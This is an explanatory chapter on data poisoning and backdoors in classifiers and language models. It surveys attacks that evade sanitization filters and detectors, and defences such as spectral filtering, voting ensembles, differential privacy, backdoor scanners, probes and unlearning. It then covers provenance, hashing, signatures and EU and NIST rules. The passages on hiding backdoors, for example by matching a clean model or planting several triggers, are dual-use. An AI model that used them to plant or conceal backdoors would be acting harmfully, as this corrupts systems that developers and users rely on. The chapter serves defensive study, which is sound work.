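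In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five automatic filters for poisoned data on simple linear classifiers. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so they designed new ones to evade them. By adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

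One of the five filters discards examples that lie far from their five nearest neighbours. It misses a group of six identical poisoned examples because each has five neighbours at distance zero. To evade filters that measure distance from an average, the researchers added each filter's limit to the attacker's optimisation problem. Such a filter only shrinks *A*, the set of poisoned examples the attacker can use, and the attacker then looks for the most harmful examples still in it.

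These attackers had the advantage of knowing the filter, the clean training data and the test cases. They also tried to make the model less accurate overall, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal an error rate of 24%. Still, the results show that a filter's success against published attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

### Spectral signatures

A poisoned picture can look ordinary and still stand out inside the network. Training strengthens whatever signal predicts the label, and a trigger predicts the attacker's label very well. The poisoned pictures in a class therefore tend to differ from the clean ones in a shared direction in the network's features, the numbers it computes from each picture. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this trace to build a filter:

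1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, compute the features of every picture and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

The method depends on how much of the class is poisoned and how far apart the two groups are. Suppose a share *s* of the class is poisoned, the features in each group have variance *σ*² in every direction, and the averages of the two groups are a distance *d* apart. Along the line between the averages,

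variance = *σ*² + *s*(1 − *s*) × *d*²

If *s* is 5% and *d* is 11*σ*, the variance is about 6.7*σ*², so this direction stands out. If *s* is 0.1% and *d* is the same, the variance is 1.12*σ*², and ordinary differences between pictures could easily hide it. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the groups if *d*² is at least 6*σ*²/*s*. That requires *d* to be at least about 11*σ* when 5% of the class is poisoned and 77*σ* when 0.1% is.

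They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In one run, the trigger made the network classify 89.8% of aeroplanes as birds. The filter removed all but seven of the 500 poisoned pictures, and the rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

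The filter also discards a lot of good data. The user has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 pictures, at most 250 of which are poisoned.

An attack that keeps the poisoned pictures close to the clean ones defeats the filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which the filter picked out 135 pictures from a class containing 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned pictures, even though the researchers had limited its search to the class that contained them. A random choice of 135 would have caught about 15, so the poisoned pictures apparently looked more typical of the class than many genuine ones.

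Spectral signatures are also hard to apply to the pretraining of language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code, but it still compares examples that share a label, and pretraining text has no natural classes. Developers instead filter web text for quality. Hu and colleagues wrote two styles of poison, and quality filters are less likely to catch the more effective one, which states the link between the trigger and the harmful command in ordinary prose. The less effective style shows transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger.

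### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that works without identifying the poisoned data. The developer divides the training data into separate shares, trains one model on each share, and uses the models' most common prediction for each case.

Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on a separate share of the data, vote on a benefit claim, and 700 answer "honest" while 300 answer "fraud". An inserted example goes into only one share, so it can change at most one vote. Even 199 inserted examples would leave "honest" ahead by at least 501 to 499, whatever they contain. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different share. The answer is therefore safe against up to 99 alterations.

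The proof requires that an example's content alone decides its share. If the developer assigned examples to shares in rotation, inserting one example could move every later one to a different share and affect all 1,000 models. Levine and Feizi add up a picture's pixel values, divide the sum by the number of shares and use the remainder to choose the share. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that an unchanged share always produces the same model.

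The department sees only the votes of models that may already be poisoned, but the same argument applies to removing poison as to adding it. If the vote is 700 to 300, removing up to 199 poisoned examples would not change the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors. A model whose share of the data contains no poison has not learned the trigger. The guarantee means that the poison did not decide the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

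The image results show that smaller shares produce weaker models. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a guaranteed correct answer.

| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
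| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

The ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were more than 92% accurate. Voting protected against nine poisoned pictures but was more than 20 percentage points less accurate. The two teams used different networks, so the comparison is only approximate.

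Voting works much better if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn features from the full set of unlabelled pictures, and only the labels need to be divided among them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy, and half of the test pictures were safe against 392 changed labels. A benefits department that trusts its claim files but not every investigator's verdict could use this version.

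There may be little room to improve on voting as a general defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, a dataset of *N* examples can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. In a dataset of a million claims, a pattern that takes 1,000 claims to learn would be safe against roughly 1,000 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible, voting comes within a constant factor of this limit.

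Voting also suppresses rare but genuine patterns. If 150 of a million genuine claims show a new kind of fraud, at most 150 of the 1,000 models were trained on an example of it, and the rest outvote them. The method cannot distinguish these claims from 150 poisoned ones.

For a large language model, the shares of training data would be far too small. In the experiments where 250 documents planted a backdoor, the largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. Each would train on about 520 million tokens, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The 501 models together would have about as many parameters as the original, but each would write far worse text.

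The voting models would also have to reach a wide enough majority on every token. If each token had a 99% chance of this, a 500-token answer would be fully guaranteed only 0.7% of the time. A developer could use voting only for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller, but the shared pretrained model would then have to be free of poison.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a calculation. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data is in a dataset, but the limit applies equally to a poisoned record. In a common version for neural networks, the training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that the noise hides any single example's contribution. For every possible outcome of training,

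probability with the record ≤ e^*ε* × probability without the record

Here e is about 2.718 and *ε* is the privacy parameter, with smaller values giving stronger protection. Suppose *ε* is 1, and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that approves a particular fraudulent claim. One poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 0.27%. Each further record multiplies the limit by e.

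| Poisoned records | Largest possible increase | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 15% |
| 7 | 1,097 times | 100% |
| 250 | about 4 × 10^108 times | 100% |

A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the guarantee sets no meaningful limit for seven or more records. To bring the factor for 250 records back to e, the developer would have to set *ε* to 0.004. That would require roughly 250 times as much noise, which would obscure much of what the model could learn, starting with the rare cases.

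The developer could instead treat everything from one website as a single record. An attacker with 250 documents on one site would then gain no more than a factor of e. This limit would not apply to an attacker who posted on 250 sites.

Even when the guarantee is empty, capping gradients and adding noise may weaken a backdoor considerably, but the developer would have to test for that. Some ways of limiting influence can backfire. Developers often penalise large weights, which reduces the effect of any one example. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a linear classifier more vulnerable, because the classifier becomes less able to fit the poisoned examples as exceptions.

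### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three regularities that the company's researchers found in backdoored models:

- A trigger captures the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable.
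- The models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor when the prompt contains only the markers that normally open a turn in a conversation.
- Part of a trigger often works. If the trigger contains the word "DEPLOYMENT", for example, "DEPLO" may be enough.

The scanner first gets the model to output memorised text. It then picks out suspicious strings, tests whether each one has the effects of a trigger, and ranks them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

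Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. In a repository of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would raise about nine correct alarms and 100 false ones, so each alarm would still need investigation.

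Microsoft also notes that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and that it needs the model's weights, so customers with only online access to a model cannot use it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds that the underlying method assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, rather than one that can appear anywhere.

Their own benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not know the trigger. The simplest search tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three other, more sophisticated searches used gradients to construct a trigger and never found the planted one.

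The researchers had put the trigger among the candidates for the simple search, an advantage that a real defender lacks. As with triggers in pictures, trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since testing every pair of tokens would take about 86 billion prompts. The search also cannot find the trigger for the benchmark attack that makes a model speak badly of a particular person whenever that person comes up.

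False alarms were common too. In one model meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe". Hughes and colleagues found that filtering tokens by how they affect the model's sensitivity to its weights removed most of these false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. They also argue that a model so easily misled is suspicious, though it may just be badly trained.

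Backdoors often respond to phrases related to their trigger, which gives a defender more to find. A backdoor planted with phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off harmful answers. But a phrase close to the trigger may have no visible effect. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment first for a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment", yet none of those phrases activated the backdoor.

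Attackers can try to hide a backdoor by training the model to match a clean one on ordinary inputs, but this technique can weaken the backdoor or make the model less capable. When Hughes and colleagues tested it, backdoors that made a model's tone negative still worked in most of the smaller models. Backdoors meant to stop a model refusing harmful requests mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% without the technique. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the training also roughly halved scores on standard tests.

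Another approach is to monitor the model in use with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers as it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes tested on models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. The probes gave a triggered input a higher score than a normal one more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers had trained them without the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

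A probe with such a score can still raise mostly false alarms. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for each request that contains the trigger. Detecting the trigger also doesn't show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's language. It found that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while suppressing other features stopped it.

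### Removing poison from a trained model

A developer who discovers poisoned data can delete it and retrain the model from scratch, but this works fully only if the developer finds all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples left the harm in place. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain that the remaining poisoned data puts the trigger back into the new model.

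A filter that misses some poisoned data may still stop the attack, depending on how much more the attacker planted than the attack needed. In one of the spectral-signature tests, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, and the backdoor still almost disappeared. But that backdoor was the weakest tested, working only 74% of the time before filtering. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and the attacker plants 2,500, deleting 80% of them leaves 500, which is still enough.

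The method in *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from one model error caused by poisoned data, traces it to the training examples responsible, and retrains the model without them. Someone must therefore identify such an error before the method can be applied.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed unlearning methods that need less. These methods adjust a trained model's weights to remove the influence of chosen examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. They gave the methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method removed the poison as well as retraining did.

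Some attacks were much easier to undo than others. One attack used 1,250 poisoned images to cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.6%. Continued training on clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained from scratch. The same method usually failed to correct targeted errors.

One reason is that training on clean examples does not change the weight of a trigger that never appears in them, as in the simple fraud classifier. Pawelczyk and colleagues found something similar in simple linear models, where poisoned examples moved the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect.

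A common audit of unlearning would have missed these failures. It checks whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had been trained on them, and most of the unlearning methods passed. The researchers then tested for faint noise patterns they had hidden in the poisoned examples and found traces of them in the supposedly cleaned models.

One of the eight methods, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more to the poisoned examples than to the rest. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple BadNets backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster's refinement reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied widely with the attack, so a good result on BadNets may not carry over to another backdoor.

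Even if nobody has identified any poisoned data, the owner can train the model further on clean data, which may weaken a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested this on speech models with a backdoor triggered by one person's voice. Clean training cut the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less in Whisper, a speech-recognition model, but only from 46.5% to 32.5% in a model that combines speech with a language model.

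Published success rates for this kind of repair may also be too high. *TARE* (2026) found that the defender's clean data in its own tests had not been independent of the attacker's poisoned data, which made the repair easier than it would be in practice. Separating the two reduced the number of successful repairs in its main image tests from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For one method, which removes parts of the network and then retrains it, the number fell from 18 of 32 to none.

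Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove an unknown backdoor from a model. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears as well. The researchers ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model they had trained to take harmful actions, such as transferring money, when it encountered a trigger.

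Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new action instead. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This is among the best results for a defender who does not know the trigger. However, the researchers tested only one model and planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. Backdoors from pretraining might be harder to remove.

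An attacker can make this repair harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's middle layers even after a successful repair. The model no longer acted on the trigger, but nobody has shown whether later training could revive the behaviour.

Removing part of the network is a cruder method. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the units that carry out attention, from their backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors targeting refusal fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When the researchers removed 90% of a model, backdoors that made its tone negative worked more often than before, even though its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

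### Whether defenders have the advantage

Timing arguably favours defenders. An attacker has to write the poison before the developer collects it and cannot change it afterwards. The developer can study the collected data for months, apply filters that did not exist when the attacker wrote the text, and retrain if they find poison. Koh and colleagues instead assumed that the filter is fixed and the attacker adapts to it, but a real attacker seldom knows the filter unless someone has stolen the selection rules.

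One argument against relying on several checks is that an attacker who keeps trying needs only one text that passes them all. If three checks each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get through. But if attackers try 100 different attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 55%. The checks are also unlikely to fail independently, because a fluent, ordinary-looking document can pass an outlier filter, a quality filter and a human reviewer for the same reason.

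For a small classifier, the argument that defenders benefit from acting after the attacker seems stronger. A benefits department holds its own training data, can retrain in minutes, and can train 1,000 models and let them vote. For a large language model, the argument that attackers have the advantage is stronger at present. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, the methods with guarantees do not scale to such models, and a developer who finds poison after a training run may have to pay for another. An organisation that downloads someone else's model has no timing advantage because it cannot inspect the training data. A developer who deletes the raw data after training also loses most of the advantage, because newer filters can no longer be used to search it.

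## Provenance, integrity checks and legal duties

A developer who keeps the raw training data can search it again when better filters appear, but only if nobody has altered the data in the meantime. Hashes and digital signatures reveal alterations. Provenance records also help, because they show where each part of the data came from and who has changed it since.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint. Anyone who keeps a file's hash can later compute a new one and compare the two to check whether the file has changed.

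NIST's standard for hash functions calls them secure partly because it is practically impossible to find a file that has a given hash. An attacker would have to do this to replace a dataset without changing its recorded hash. For a 256-bit hash, this would take about 10^77 attempts, or more than 10^57 years at a trillion attempts a second.

A dishonest supplier could also create a harmless dataset and a harmful one with the same hash, get the first approved and then deliver the second. For a 256-bit hash, this takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than current computers can make. But in 2017 researchers produced two files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit hashes, so a buyer should check which function a supplier uses.

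A hash does not protect a dataset if an attacker can change both. An attacker who can edit a dataset can probably also edit a list of hashes in the same folder.

### Signatures

A digital signature ties the hash to a secret number, the private key, which only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. RSA, one of the methods in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, works like this when the numbers are tiny:

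1. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 secret.
2. The file's hash is 5. The signer computes 5^7 = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.
3. A user computes 14^3 = 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the file's hash.
4. If somebody alters the file and its hash becomes 6, the signature no longer matches.

A forger needs the secret 7 to sign the altered file. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can easily work it out from the public numbers. Real keys use a product more than 600 digits long, which nobody can factor with today's computers. A large quantum computer might be able to, so in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards designed to resist such machines.

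According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures the user that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The assurance about who signed depends on the signer keeping the key safe, because a thief who copies it can produce valid signatures.

Provenance and integrity checks do not show whether data is true, current or harmless. A contractor can sign poisoned examples with a valid key. A signature on the Minab school's entry in the US target database would still have matched on the morning of the strike, because the problem was that nobody had updated the entry.

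NIST's classification of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), shows that these checks can detect changes to a file but not errors already in it. According to NIST's web page for the report, the institute uploaded a corrected file on 1 April 2025, with updated author affiliations and better descriptions of the figures. The April file would fail a check against the March file's hash, although most readers would not notice the difference. In June NIST announced an error on page x, but a signature made before then would still match the file containing it.

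### A web picture that changes after listing

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures there. To keep replaced pictures out of the downloaded dataset, its publisher can list a hash of each original picture next to its address. The download program computes the hash of each picture it receives and discards the picture if its hash differs from the listed one. To pass this check, the attacker would need a harmful picture with exactly the same hash as the original.

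The check also discards many pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed, as happened with the CC-3M dataset. A perceptual hash is a looser fingerprint that stays almost the same when somebody resizes a picture. But a looser check would probably also accept many pictures altered by the clean-label attacks described earlier, because those changes were too slight for people to see. Neither kind of hash protects against a picture that was already harmful when the maintainer listed it.

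### The agencies' guidance

In May 2025, NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners recommended hashes and signatures in their guidance on AI data security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the partners, published the same text. The guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It also recommends ten general practices, which the table groups by the failure they address.

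| Failure | Recommended practices | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data from an unreliable source | 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | A source with a good reputation is out of date |
| Changes after collection | 2. Check hashes during storage and transfer<br>3. Sign the original and every revision<br>4. Process data on trusted infrastructure | The data was wrong before anyone signed it |
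| Theft and unauthorised access | 5. Classify data and limit access<br>6. Encrypt it<br>7. Use certified storage devices<br>9. Erase drives before reusing or discarding them | People with permission misuse it |
| Exposure of personal data | 8. Mask the data, add noise, or train without pooling it | The model becomes less accurate |
| Threats that change over time | 10. Keep repeating the risk assessment | The assessors overlook something |

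Practices 5 to 9 mainly keep data confidential, although access limits also make tampering harder. None of the ten practices deals specifically with drift. To address drift, the agencies separately recommend monitoring the system's inputs and outputs and regularly retraining the model on current data.

The ten practices do not address several important failures. They do not correct a fraud verdict that an authorised investigator got wrong, or add self-employed people to a dataset that has none, although the agencies call for representative data elsewhere in the guidance. They do not detect a chip that calculates the wrong score, because a hash computed afterwards will match the wrong score. They would not have stopped Robodebt, which used genuine figures in the wrong formula. Using authoritative sources would not have corrected the Minab entry, because the target database was the military's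 authoritative source.

The agencies recommend much the same supply-chain fixes for address lists and Wikipedia snapshots as the researchers who found the weaknesses. They also want maintainers of the lists to download the pictures regularly and check for changes. They advise anyone using another company's model to ask for a certificate that its training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate offers limited assurance because it covers only known compromises, so a developer who never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

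Hashes offer little help with data crawled from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare with and legitimate pages change often. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning harder, but it also removes rare information that only one site has published, and it would work poorly against a propaganda network that runs many sites. The agencies advise organisations not to use crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

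Two other pieces of advice look weak. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but later in 2025 the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed that a simple backdoor can work equally well with over 20 times as much clean data. The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in performance probably indicate drift and sudden ones an attack. But one of their own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would be sudden, and a backdoor may cause no visible change.

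### Keeping records about data

A datasheet is a document that describes a dataset. The version Gebru and colleagues proposed covers the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of all the components in a product, and developers are now extending it to datasets and models.

These documents describe a dataset at one moment. Version control adds the dataset's history by saving each version with its hash, its author and the reason for the change. The agencies recommend keeping this history in a signed log where people can add entries but not alter old ones. One way to build such a log is to store the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change.

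A log like this is most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose a benefits department discovers that a corrupt investigator labelled 2,000 of its million training records. The department can use the log to find all 2,000 and every model trained on them, rather than searching the whole million and probably missing some. Finding nearly all of the manipulated records can be very important, because retraining can fail if some remain.

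A permanent log can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, such as the 14-month limit DWP set for its training records. The department could keep the records outside the log and store only their hashes and histories in it. It could then delete a record without breaking the chain, though it would have to make sure the remaining entry did not identify anyone.

Access limits work best when they separate tasks. If the people who edit the training data cannot approve a new version, a corrupt editor needs an accomplice, and an intruder needs more than one stolen password.

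For records that a system reads when it makes a decision, an expiry date can force somebody to check them again. If a share *r* of entries goes out of date each year and staff check every entry once every *T* years, about *r* × *T*/2 of the entries are wrong on average. With *r* at 2%, that is 5% for a check every five years and 1% for a yearly check. If one check costs *c* and leaving an entry wrong costs *h* a year, the yearly cost per entry is

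*c*/*T* + *h* × *r* × *T*/2

The best interval between checks is *T* = √(2*c*/(*h* × *r*)). If a wrong entry costs 100 times as much per year as a check, this interval is one year. At 10,000 times as much, it is about five weeks. An entry that could lead to an air strike should therefore expire much sooner than one that determines where a letter goes.

An expiry date on a data entry protects people only if the system blocks the entry's use after that date. Before the Minab strike, commanders bypassed the software's reminders to check old intelligence.

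### How well developers document public data

The best evidence comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace the origins and licences of AI datasets. Licences matter mainly for copyright, but they also give a rough idea of how carefully people pass on information about data.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On popular sharing sites, more than 70% had no stated licence. Searching papers and original web pages reduced this to 30%, so much of the licence information existed but had not been passed on with the data. Among the analysed datasets that did show a licence on Hugging Face, 66% belonged in a different category of permitted use, often a stricter one.

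A larger audit by Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covered 3,916 datasets. It found no licence or statement of intended use for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets. For 79% of the text, measured in tokens, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with restrictions on its sources. For 15% of the synthetic text datasets, the source model was listed as ChatGPT without a version, so a developer who later learned of a fault in one version could not tell whether it affected them.

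Provenance and licence information also gets lost between datasets and the products built on them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) could link only 39,942 of 152,246 Hugging Face models (26%) to their training datasets. The models' pages named 12,514 datasets, but the researchers could not identify about 19% of them. Only 28% of models trained on a dataset with a full licence and copyright notice kept that notice, and only 6% of applications using a properly documented model kept the model's notice.

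Voluntary disclosure of training data seems to be declining. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Part of the decline probably reflects downloads shifting from small models that classify text to large ones that generate text and pictures. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that 39.35% of about 98,000 bills of materials for Hugging Face models contained any dataset information.

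These figures all concern public data and models, so they do not show how well a bank or a benefits office documents its own records. They also measure only whether documentation exists, and a carefully documented dataset can still contain wrong labels.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for the data used for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

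Article 10 governs the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The table pairs each duty in the current text (the European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026) with a failure it might prevent.

| Duty | Failure it could prevent |
| --- | --- |
| Manage design choices, and assess whether enough suitable data is available | Training on whatever data is easiest to get |
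| Manage how data is collected and its origin, including the original purpose of personal data | Data from an unknown source |
| Manage labelling, cleaning, updating and other preparation | Wrong labels and old examples |
| State assumptions about what the data measures | Treating an investigator's verdict as proof of fraud |
| Look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and reduce them | Verdicts that are harsher on one group |
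| Identify gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them | A dataset with no self-employed people |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data with suitable statistical properties | Good average accuracy that hides errors in a small group |
| Take account of the place and setting where the system will operate | Satellite images from the wrong region |

The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose. The Commission's short summary omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound absolute. The legal text is more realistic, since even widely used test sets have several per cent of their labels wrong. However, it sets no maximum error rate. If a system does not involve training a model, these duties apply only to its test data.

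Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not cover the record that a system reads about a particular person. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, but data can meet that standard and still be incorrect. For personal data, the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation fills much of this gap.

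artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. That wording seems broad enough to include faulty chips. If a system keeps learning in use, the developer must limit the risk that the system's biased outputs become its future training data.

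The article also covers poisoning by name, requiring developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The same duty covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not prescribe a method or a success rate. Many published defences fail against new attacks, so a fixed method would soon be outdated, but the flexible wording leaves developers and regulators to argue over what is appropriate.

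The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the unchanged design. A bank could therefore start using a credit model in November 2027 and avoid these duties for as long as the design stayed the same. It is less clear whether retraining the same design on new data would count as a significant change. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so people who apply for benefits could wait almost four more years for this protection.

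### NIST's voluntary classification

The AI Act names several kinds of attack without describing them in detail. Developers can find a fuller list in the classification by Vassilev and colleagues, which first separates predictive systems, such as fraud classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and then sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

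Each type of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning in both predictive and generative systems. Two organisations that use the same code in an incident report or contract can be fairly sure they mean the same type of attack. The list also distinguishes clean-label, targeted and backdoor poisoning, which Article 15 groups together, and has a separate entry for instructions hidden in documents that a chatbot reads.

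NIST's classification is voluntary, and it does not set an acceptable level of risk because that depends on how a system is used. It also leaves out failures that don't involve an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. A benefits office that worked through the whole classification would consider poisoning but might never check whether its claimants' addresses were up to date.

### Whether provenance records should be mandatory

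The AI Act includes some provenance requirements. Developers of high-risk systems will have to describe the origin of their data in technical documents for regulators, and developers of new general-purpose models must already publish a summary of their training content. A stronger rule would require a detailed record tracing every dataset from its collection to each model trained on it.

The argument for such a rule is that the people who can most easily keep these records are not the ones who most need them. A dataset's maker can note its source in a few minutes, but a hospital that uses a model three steps down the supply chain may be unable to find it out. The researchers never found the licences for 30% of datasets, which suggests that this information can be hard to recover later. Makers gain little from the extra work, and the decline in disclosure since 2022 suggests that too few will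 do it voluntarily.

Cost is a common objection to provenance requirements, and Mahari and colleagues cite the effort of attributing data at modern scale as one reason developers neglect it. The cost depends on what the law requires. An automatic log entry with a web address, a date and a hash might take 200 bytes, so logging 10 billion web pages would take 2 terabytes, which costs very little to store compared with training a large model. Having a person check each page for one minute would take about 19,000 years of nonstop work. A law could reasonably require automatic logs for web data and reserve human checks for small datasets used in important decisions.

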